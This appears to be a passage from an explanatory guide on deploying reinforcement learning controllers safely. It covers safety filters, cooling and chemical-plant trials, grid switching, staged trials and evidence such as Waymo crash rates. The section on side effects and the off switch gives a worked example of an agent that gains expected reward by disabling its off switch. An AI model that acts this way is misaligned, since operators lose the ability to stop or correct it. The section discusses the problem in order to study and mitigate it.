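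Designers can instead limit the average cost in the worst 1% of years. That average is £1,000 for the policy with minor damage and £100,000 for the policy that risks the depot, so a limit of £10,000 would exclude the second policy. It would still allow a policy that risks a fire, if the fire were rare enough. A policy may also break either limit many times during training before it learns to meet it. To prevent particular disasters, engineers need limits on individual actions and a way to enforce them.

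### Filters and fallback controllers

A filter checks each action before it reaches the equipment and blocks those that break a rule. Some rules need no prediction. To stop a chiller from being set below 40°F, for example, the filter only has to compare two numbers. But if the rule is that the water must stay below 45°F for the next 15 minutes, the filter needs a model that predicts what each action will do. Harmful actions can get through if that model is wrong or if nobody wrote a rule against them.

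The filter also has to look far enough ahead. A bus that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 37.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, and about 67 metres from 20. If a barrier is 50 metres away, the filter should stop the bus from reaching 20 metres per second, even though the bus would not hit the barrier within the next second.

A fallback controller can help only if it takes over while there is still time to recover. This suits cooling, because buildings usually warm up slowly and already have a controller that can keep them cool. A fallback is harder to find for a racing drone a few centimetres from a gate.

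### Cooling two commercial buildings

The commercial cooling controller from earlier sections combined a filter with a fallback. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and Google tested it at two sites with Trane, which supplies building management systems. One site cooled several university buildings, and the other contained shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

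The agent did not operate the machinery directly. It chose 12 settings, such as the target water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps to run, and existing controllers carried them out. The building's own system checked the settings and could change them first. Every five minutes, the agent went through four steps:

1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 rules about the settings themselves.
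2. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with the sensor readings covered by 24 further limits.
3. The agent discarded any combination that seemed likely to break one of those limits.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the best energy prediction, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions it explored, favouring promising combinations on which the networks disagreed.

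The agent therefore planned in use, but only by comparing the predicted results of its next action. It did not search during training.

For a reading that must not exceed a limit u, the filter kept a combination if

μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the networks' average prediction and σ is the standard deviation of their predictions. With a limit of 45°F, the filter would keep a combination with an average of 44.2 and a spread of 0.5, because the total is 44.7. It would discard one with an average of 44.6 and a spread of 0.6.

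With that margin, a combination that only just passed would break the limit about 16% of the time if the prediction errors were normally distributed with the same spread. Luo and colleagues could accept this because small violations were tolerable. Reducing the risk to one in a million would require a margin of about 4.75 standard deviations, and even that would be too small if all ten networks made the same mistake.

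If no combination passed, Trane's ordinary control program took over. It also took over if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or if either team became uncomfortable and switched the agent off. Only a Trane operator could then switch the agent back on. This is a good design because a fault can't put the agent back in control.

The filter's early networks often made predictions that didn't depend on the settings. A filter based on such a network would pass every combination of settings or none. Trane's program had rarely varied the settings, so its records, like those from Lazic and colleagues' data centre, contained little information about their effects. Luo and colleagues found the problem by checking whether predictions changed as engineers expected, for example when the number of chillers changed. They then chose the networks' inputs by hand and trained only on the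 agent's own data, which was more varied, although Trane's program had produced about ten times as much. Cautious exploration therefore improved the safety filter as well as the energy savings.

The rules also needed work, because building managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to list every limit as an inequality. Some rules contradicted each other and left the agent with no permitted action. Others were so tight that Trane's program broke them as well.

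The 9% and 13% energy savings come from trials of about three months at each site. The agent alternated daily with Trane's program, and the team compared hours with similar weather and demand. Trane's program was a fairly strong baseline because engineers had tuned it before the trial. The agent broke the limits about as often as that program did. Its savings were smaller when the weather was hot and demand was high, and the trials took place between the warmer and cooler seasons, so savings over a full year could differ.

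The agent also learned to work around badly calibrated sensors. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, so the agent set that chiller to 47°F to get 45°F at the main one. This saved energy and obeyed the rule. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been too warm and every check would still have passed.

### A data centre that allowed no experiments

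Lazic and colleagues' data-centre controller, described earlier, began with three hours of cautious experiments. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a policy entirely on past records covering 15 to 20 months from two server rooms in China. Every five minutes, the policy set the fan speed and water valve of each air-cooling unit it controlled. It used a learned model to represent conditions in the room, but not to plan, either in training or in use.

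Safety entered through the reward, which subtracted a penalty for each temperature sensor in proportion to

ln(1 + e^(T − ρ))

where T is the temperature and ρ is the limit. This is 0.69 at the limit, 1.31 at one degree above it and 5.01 at five degrees above. The penalty discourages overheating but does not forbid it, so a large enough energy saving could outweigh it.

The data centre's operator limited the possible harm by handing over control in stages. The policy first controlled four units in each room, then six, then all ten or eleven, while the existing controllers ran any units not yet handed over. The software also averaged each command with the previous four, which prevented sudden changes.

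In more than 2,000 hours of operation, the rooms never exceeded their temperature limit. For each kilowatt-hour the servers used, the cooling units used 14% to 21% less electricity than under the old controllers. The cooling units used only about 4% to 6% as much electricity as the servers, so the saving was roughly 1% of the servers' consumption. The tests in which the policy controlled all the units took place months after the comparison periods, although the team chose periods with similar server loads.

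It isn't clear that reinforcement learning was necessary. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) points out that classical gradient-based optimisation, a standard engineering method, is absent from research on data-centre cooling. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

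### Two valves in a chemical plant

At a Japanese plant owned by ENEOS Materials, a distillation column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not done this well.

The engineering company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement learning policy on a simulator of the column. According to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, engineers first reviewed the policy's behaviour and retrained it if they couldn't explain its actions. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. After that, the policy controlled the valves directly, within fixed limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks, which automatically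 intervene in dangerous conditions, stayed active.

The policy ran for 35 days in early 2022 without an operator taking over. Yokogawa (2023) announced the policy's formal adoption after about a year of tests, and reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 it had been in routine service for more than four years. Yokogawa describes training the policy in a simulator but doesn't mention any search when it chooses an action.

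Operators did not trust the AI at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several calls from operators during the 35 days. They asked whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators could stop it at any time and return to normal control.

These accounts come from companies with an interest in the product, and the 40% figure compares the policy with people, not with another automatic method. Four years of service is still unusually good evidence that the policy is useful and reliable. Yokogawa has since installed several agents at a Saudi gas plant, again after training in a simulator. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that the plant initially used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, a chemical that removes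 acidic gases.

### Side effects and the off switch

A *side effect* is a change that an agent causes while pursuing its goal and that its reward does not measure. In Amodei and colleagues' example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase in its way. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they could never list everything the robot might damage.

The policy at the Chinese data centre could have had a side effect of this kind. It saved energy by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly wider, which might have shifted work to the equipment that chilled the water. Zhan and colleagues compared the water temperature and pump speed before and after the policy took over and found no noticeable change.

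Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent for any change to its environment. If the penalty measures distance from the starting situation, the agent will also try to prevent changes that people or nature would have made anyway. Designers could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But doing nothing can be harmful, for example if a robot is holding a heavy box. A known safe policy may make a better baseline.

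Another idea is to penalise the *ability* to cause harm, so that a robot wouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. That ability is hard to measure. One common measure of influence counts a button that cuts power to a million homes the same as a light switch, because each offers a single yes-or-no choice. Penalising influence could even encourage a robot to break a vase now, because that removes the option of breaking it later.

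Researchers have tested some of these ideas in simple settings. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a small grid world where an agent must reach its destination without making an irreversible change. The paper also reports some success with a method that treats the stated reward as incomplete. The commercial cooling agent and the chemical-plant policy rely on simpler protection from a narrow set of actions, written limits and an off switch.

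An off switch is less reliable if the agent can affect it. Suppose an agent expects 100 points for finishing a job and 40 if an operator stops it halfway, and predicts a 10% chance of being stopped. Disabling the switch would raise its expected score by 6 points. Amodei and colleagues mention a possible remedy in which the agent works with a person to achieve that person's goals, rather than pursuing a fixed reward. They thought the field was still a long way from practical systems that model people well enough to avoid side effects in general.

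None of the commercial cooling agent's 12 settings affected its off switch, and it predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Byrnes's concern about agents that resist correction, discussed earlier, applies to much more capable planners with a wider choice of actions. For the cooling agent, a more practical concern is whether the ordinary controller can take over safely when the agent is switched off.

### Switching the power grid

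When a power line is close to overloading, grid operators can pay some power stations to produce more and others less (redispatching). They can also reroute power at little cost by changing how lines connect inside a substation, but there are too many possible arrangements for people to check them all.

Power grid switching looks like a good problem for an AlphaZero-style agent because the actions are separate steps, engineers can simulate the flow of power, and a switch that helps now may cause trouble later. But a bad switch can overload a line, and the failure can spread until it causes a blackout. Operators can reverse the switch, but not the damage from the blackout. They therefore normally follow the N-1 rule, which means running the grid so that it would survive the loss of any single component.

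Between 2019 and 2023, researchers tested agents on simulated grids in a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that won a 2022 competition and reduced the average amount of redispatching by 60%. The 2023 winners used model-free learning, and systems without reinforcement learning also reached the top three in several competitions.

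*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) studied the AlphaZero approach on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 203 distinct actions. The agents searched both in training and in use, with up to 250 simulations per decision. Without intervention, the grid survived for 10.5% of the test period on average. It survived for 91.8% with a strong model-free agent and 98.4% with the best AlphaZero-style agent. That agent's reward depended only on whether the grid survived. A more complicated reward with several objectives gave much worse results.

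Search seems to have contributed more than learning here. A version that searched without a learned policy or value function to guide it still survived about 90% of the period. The AlphaZero-style agents needed about 40 million training steps, compared with 100,000 for the strong model-free agent.

An average survival of 98.4% is an excellent competition result but would be unacceptable on a real grid. It could mean that 97 of every 100 runs reach the end and three fail halfway. Real grids are also far larger than the test grid.

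Grid operators have moved towards tools that search without reinforcement learning. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes software that TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, developed for part of its network with nine controllable substations. In the evening, the software calculates the power flows for the permitted arrangements and uses a shortest-path method to build plans for the next day. Operators then choose one of about 20 to 30 varied plans. The calculation can take an hour because no power line needs an immediate response.

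*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) improved on this kind of search by limiting how often a plan may switch. Once the power flows had been calculated, the program found every best trade-off for a very congested day in under three minutes. It also found plans with few switches and no predicted overloads that an evolutionary search had missed. The calculation uses a simplified model of power flow, so engineers have to check voltage and stability separately.

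Other operators are also cautious. NESO, which runs Britain's electricity system, found that 13 operators in Europe, Asia and the United States had partly developed tools for this purpose in operation. In the same project, it found that no tool yet handled overloads, voltage and stability automatically, accurately and at scale, and that operators still used the tools only in tests or for limited control-room support. A few operators were at an early stage with machine learning. The German project *InnOpTEM* included reinforcement learning as one of four approaches, and its results mainly support human decisions.

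### Whether recommending is safer

Amodei and colleagues argued that a system that only makes recommendations can usually do less harm than one with direct control, because people can correct it. They need enough time to do so. The commercial cooling agent made 288 decisions a day, and an operator who spent two minutes checking each one would need 9.6 hours. TenneT's operators choose one plan for the whole day, so they can examine it properly.

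Even with enough time, people may come to rely on advice that is almost always right. Suppose a system gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 decisions, and its operators initially catch 80% of these mistakes. One decision in 5,000 then causes harm. If years of good advice make the operators less attentive and they catch only 20%, the rate rises to one in 1,250. They may also lose the practice they need to take over in an emergency.

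People can also ignore advice that would have helped. Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss grid operator, describes a tool that recommended how to buy control energy, which corrects short-term imbalances between supply and demand. Operators often had no time to analyse all the data, and they hardly used the tool because it took too long to use. Swissgrid brought in interns to help them, then made the tool fully automatic between January and May 2025. Operators still check the results regularly. Swissgrid calls the tool AI but does not describe it as reinforcement learning.

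Having the policy recommend actions for a person to carry out is a useful safeguard for slow decisions that the person can check independently. For fast decisions, automatic limits and a tested fallback controller are probably safer than an operator who has to approve hundreds of actions a day. The chemical plant used recommendations as a six-month test, during which operators entered the settings by hand and could find faults before the policy controlled the valves. After that, safe operation did not depend on someone approving every move.

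## Evidence and approval before deployment

At the chemical plant, the policy first ran in simulation, then made recommendations, and only then took direct control. Each stage can reveal failures that the previous one can't, and the early stages do little harm if the policy is bad.

### From simulation to full control

Suppose a bus depot wants a learned policy to decide when to replace engines. Its engineers can test the policy on thousands of simulated fleets, including under conditions too dangerous to create on purpose. These tests show where the policy breaks rules or makes poor decisions in the situations the engineers included, but they don't reveal mistakes in the simulator. The engineers can also estimate the policy's results from past records, if the records have good enough coverage.

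The next stage is **silent running**, in which the policy receives live data and chooses actions, but the incumbent stays in control. This can reveal missing sensor readings, slow responses and decisions that make no sense to the mechanics, but not the consequences of the policy's decisions. If the manager replaces an engine that the policy would have kept, nobody learns whether the old engine would have failed. The policy is also never tested on the older fleet that its own decisions would have produced.

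In a **limited trial**, the policy controls a few buses, and a fallback controller can take over. The depot now sees the policy's real consequences, but probably not rare failures or problems that appear only at full scale. For example, the workshop may have room for ten buses sent for early repairs, but a hundred would have to queue. Alibaba's bidding policy likewise gained far less with a thousand advertisers than with ten.

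**Wider use with monitoring** can reveal rare failures, seasonal changes and slow damage, but only once they have started to cause harm. The depot should therefore decide beforehand which results would make it switch back to the old rule.

Facebook's notification policy, described earlier, went through similar steps. Rawat adds that when the policy reached live users, a separate controller kept its sending rate close to the old system's. This also made the comparison with the old system fairer, since a policy could otherwise get more clicks just by sending more notifications.

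### Three ways to make a fair comparison

A live trial has to estimate what would have happened without the policy. A randomised trial randomly assigns some buses to the policy and leaves the rest as a comparison group, but the result can still mislead if the two groups affect each other. If the policy's buses fill the workshop, the other buses wait longer for repairs, and the policy looks better than it is.

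Where units can't be separated, the whole system can alternate between the policy and the incumbent, as DiDi's did every three hours. The commercial cooling trials alternated daily, and Rawat notes that the team discarded the first two hours after each switch to limit the influence of the previous controller. Alternation suits effects that fade quickly. It wouldn't work for engine replacement, because an engine neglected one week may fail the next, when the other controller is running.

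The third option is to compare the policy's results with those of similar units. Suppose monthly breakdowns fall from 20 to 14 at the depot with the policy, and from 20 to 17 at a similar depot without it. The *difference-in-differences* estimate is that the policy prevented 6 − 3 = 3 breakdowns a month. This is right only if breakdowns at the two depots would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Companies often use weaker comparisons. According to *Assessing the Impact* (2021), airlines testing a new pricing system often compare its revenue with revenue from the same period of the previous year, or from one similar market. The paper instead uses routes where nothing changed to predict what the affected routes would have earned without the new system.

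### Prices on Tmall

Alibaba could not randomise prices across customers on its Tmall shopping site because showing them different prices at the same time was illegal. *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared products instead of customers. A policy set discounts for 500 luxury products while managers priced 2,000 similar ones. The policy had first learned from past pricing decisions. It was model-free and did not plan in training or in use.

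For 15 days both groups kept their normal prices, and their results were almost identical. A 15-day sale followed.

| | Before the sale, both groups | Sale, learned policy | Sale, managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per visitor | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Profit per visitor | 0.06 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

Liu and colleagues rescaled revenue and profit separately, so the two rows can't be compared. Because the groups started at the same level, the estimated effect is the gap between them during the sale, 0.06 for revenue and 0.20 for profit. The managers had raised revenue by selling below cost.

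In a second experiment, the policy priced 1,000 everyday products and managers priced 3,000 similar ones. The average increase in revenue per visitor since the previous year was 5.1 times as large for the policy's products as for the managers'. This ratio compares increases, so it can be large even when both increases are small. If the managers' revenue per visitor had risen from 100 to 101, for example, the policy's would have needed to rise only from 100 to 105.1.

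The law prohibited randomising customers but not products. *Context-Based Dynamic Pricing with Online Clustering* (2019) describes a trial of a different pricing algorithm at Tmall's supermarket, in which researchers randomly chose 40 of 390 slow-selling products for the algorithm to price. Revenue per customer rose more for those products than for the rest on 26 of 30 days. Random choice is more trustworthy than matching because nobody has to judge which products are similar. With either design, a discount on one handbag may take sales from another in the comparison group, and the trial would then overstate the gain.

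### Five hotels in Shanghai

A Chinese budget hotel chain faced the same restriction on prices, with a much smaller sample. In *A reinforcement learning approach for hotel revenue management*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested a policy that chose an average discount of 10%, 20% or 30% for each night's rooms. An ordinary optimiser then divided the rooms among booking channels. The policy was model-free, did not plan, and updated itself daily from completed stays. Rawat reports that it chose at random a tenth of the time, but always stayed within one discount step of its current best choice.

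The chain drew five hotels at random from ten candidates and ran the trial from March to June 2015. With so few hotels, a trade fair next to one of them could distort a simple comparison. The team therefore built a *synthetic control* for each hotel, a weighted mixture of hotels chosen from 271 others in Shanghai to resemble it. Suppose a hotel's past revenue closely followed 60% of hotel A's plus 40% of hotel B's. If A now earns 200 yuan per room and B earns 250, the hotel's expected revenue is 220 yuan per room. If it actually earns 246, the estimated gain is 11.8%.

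The average gain in revenue per available room across the five hotels was 11.8% (p = 0.009). Room rates rose by 5.9% and occupancy by 5.2%, but neither change was statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that the policy raised revenue in these hotels, but weaker evidence of whether it did so through higher rates or higher occupancy. It is also a poor guide to how large the gain would be elsewhere, because it covered only five hotels in one city over four months. The chain adopted the system after the trial.

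### What a clean record proves

A trial of this size can measure revenue, but it can't show that a serious accident is rare enough. If each of n independent trials causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing none is, as before, (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about 3 and

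p ≈ 3 / n

A thousand bus trips without a crash do not rule out a crash rate as high as 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million crash-free trips.

Road deaths are a hard case because human drivers travel huge distances between fatal crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared human drivers with cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. These figures cover the areas and years in which Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024, and exclude freeways.

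Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles. By the rule above, their true fatal crash rate could still have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Lowering that upper limit to the human rate would have taken about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, or about 215 million miles with one.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them. To show that the cars matched the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

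The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Miles driven by last year's software count as evidence for this year's version only if the new version is at least as safe. An agent that keeps learning has the same problem after every update, because no single version has much of a record.

Developers can get an answer sooner by counting injuries, which are far more common than deaths. But injuries are an imperfect proxy for deaths, because a system could prevent many minor collisions while causing an occasional fatal one.

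### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis have covered enough miles for useful comparisons of injuries, but it is unclear how much of their record is due to reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues' 2024 review found reinforcement learning in city driving only in simulation and confined tests. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), a Waymo paper, reported that a policy trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning failed less often in difficult simulated situations than one trained by imitation alone, but this does not establish what runs in the taxis. Crash statistics can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because they measure the whole service, including its sensors, maps and remote staff.

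Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because driverless car companies have had to report even trivial contact, while people often don't report real crashes. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised automated cars from several companies, and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them to the police. That 22% included 64 crashes involving Waymo cars with no human driver, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

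The difference varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two of these crashes there. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They had only three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether they were better or worse than human drivers at avoiding them.

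Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, about 3 compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers. The reduction was 85% in a peer-reviewed 2025 study of 56 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, and 92% in Waymo's update at 170 million miles.

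For injuries of any severity, the two 2026 comparisons reach almost the same percentage from very different rates.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021 to 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo counts any reported injury, including minor ones that Teoh and colleagues judged unlikely to reach the police, and it adjusts the human rate upwards. Each comparison is meant to treat driverless cars and human drivers alike. Comparing Waymo's own rate with the lower human rate would give a reduction of only 55%, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its baseline.

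Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human baseline far too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues partly agree, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and beating it does not make a car safe. Before release, Waymo also compares its software with a model of an attentive, sober driver. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers from road data, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive and sober.

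Analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). In Teoh and colleagues' data, nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The team had no mileage figures by speed limit, so it couldn't tell how much of Waymo's advantage came from using slower streets. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which left fewer people to injure, a real benefit but not evidence of better driving.

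There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver in most of the cities they serve. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so this evidence doesn't extend to them. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports the Institute's complaint that patchy national data make accurate comparisons difficult. A good average safety record may also not protect a company from the consequences of one terrible failure. Cruise, a rival service, ended its driverless operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

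### What a safety case adds to test results

Waymo uses a safety framework and a *safety case* to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. It uses its crash comparison only afterwards, to check that decision. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. If the evidence is that a policy succeeded in 1,000 trials, for example, the safety case also has to explain why those trials represent the conditions the policy will meet and why that success rate is good enough.

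*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL. Engineers first decide what the whole system must do to be safe, then turn this into requirements for the policy. They plan the training and the tests, train the policy, verify it, and check it inside the complete system. They record their argument and evidence at each stage, and return to an earlier stage if a requirement fails.

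The team demonstrated the process on a simulated delivery vehicle whose policy was model-free and did not plan. The vehicle had to reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60% of missions, spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. A separate verification team wrote tests that the developers could not see in advance.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
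|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random starts | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The policy seemed to pass with random starts but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advised revising the training and test plans. The hidden tests were useful because they focused on a situation that the overall average obscured, and because the developers could not tune the policy to pass them.

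Even the apparent passes were weak evidence that the system met its requirements. With 1,000 trials, a success rate of 60.2% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. An average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones also doesn't show that every mission stayed within 20. A safety case makes such gaps easier to find because reviewers can compare each requirement with the evidence for it. They still have to make that comparison, and the argument depends on its assumptions about where and how people will use the system.

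AMLAS-RL also calls for checks on behaviour that no requirement mentions. For example, the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse. It could still reach its goal and avoid the obstacle, but damage the goods it was carrying.

### What regulators require

Regulators have mostly written their rules for software that stays the same after approval. The table describes three important documents as issued in 2024.

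| Document | What it requires | Could a continually learning agent comply? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency, guidance on machine learning | Evidence about the training data, the learning process and the finished model, which developers freeze before approval | No. The guidance left out both reinforcement learning and learning in service |
| EU AI Act, for safety components of critical infrastructure | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, and an assessment before use | Possibly, if the provider specified the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them |
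| US Food and Drug Administration, guidance on changes to AI medical devices | A plan describing the intended changes, how the maker will test them, and their likely effects | Possibly, if every update stays within the authorised plan |

The aviation guidance gave developers no agreed way to show that a learned policy was acceptable. This is a serious obstacle in practice, even though the guidance did not ban reinforcement learning. Freezing a policy would have removed only one of the two difficulties.

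The AI Act's infrastructure category covers safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Its preamble describes these components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitors. An agent that controls cooling only to save energy might therefore fall outside the category, while a learned system that decides when to shut down an overheating plant would probably fall inside it. The Act requires a new assessment for a substantial change, but changes the provider specified at the start do not count as substantial.

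The American guidance is similar and allows for updates that software makes automatically. A device that retrained overnight, ran a fixed set of tests, and kept its old policy if any test failed could plausibly fit such a plan. A sepsis policy that changed after every patient would be much harder to fit, because its maker would have to validate each new version before the next patient arrived. Automatic tests could catch a sudden loss of accuracy, but a rare fatal error could persist through many updates before anyone had enough cases to detect it.
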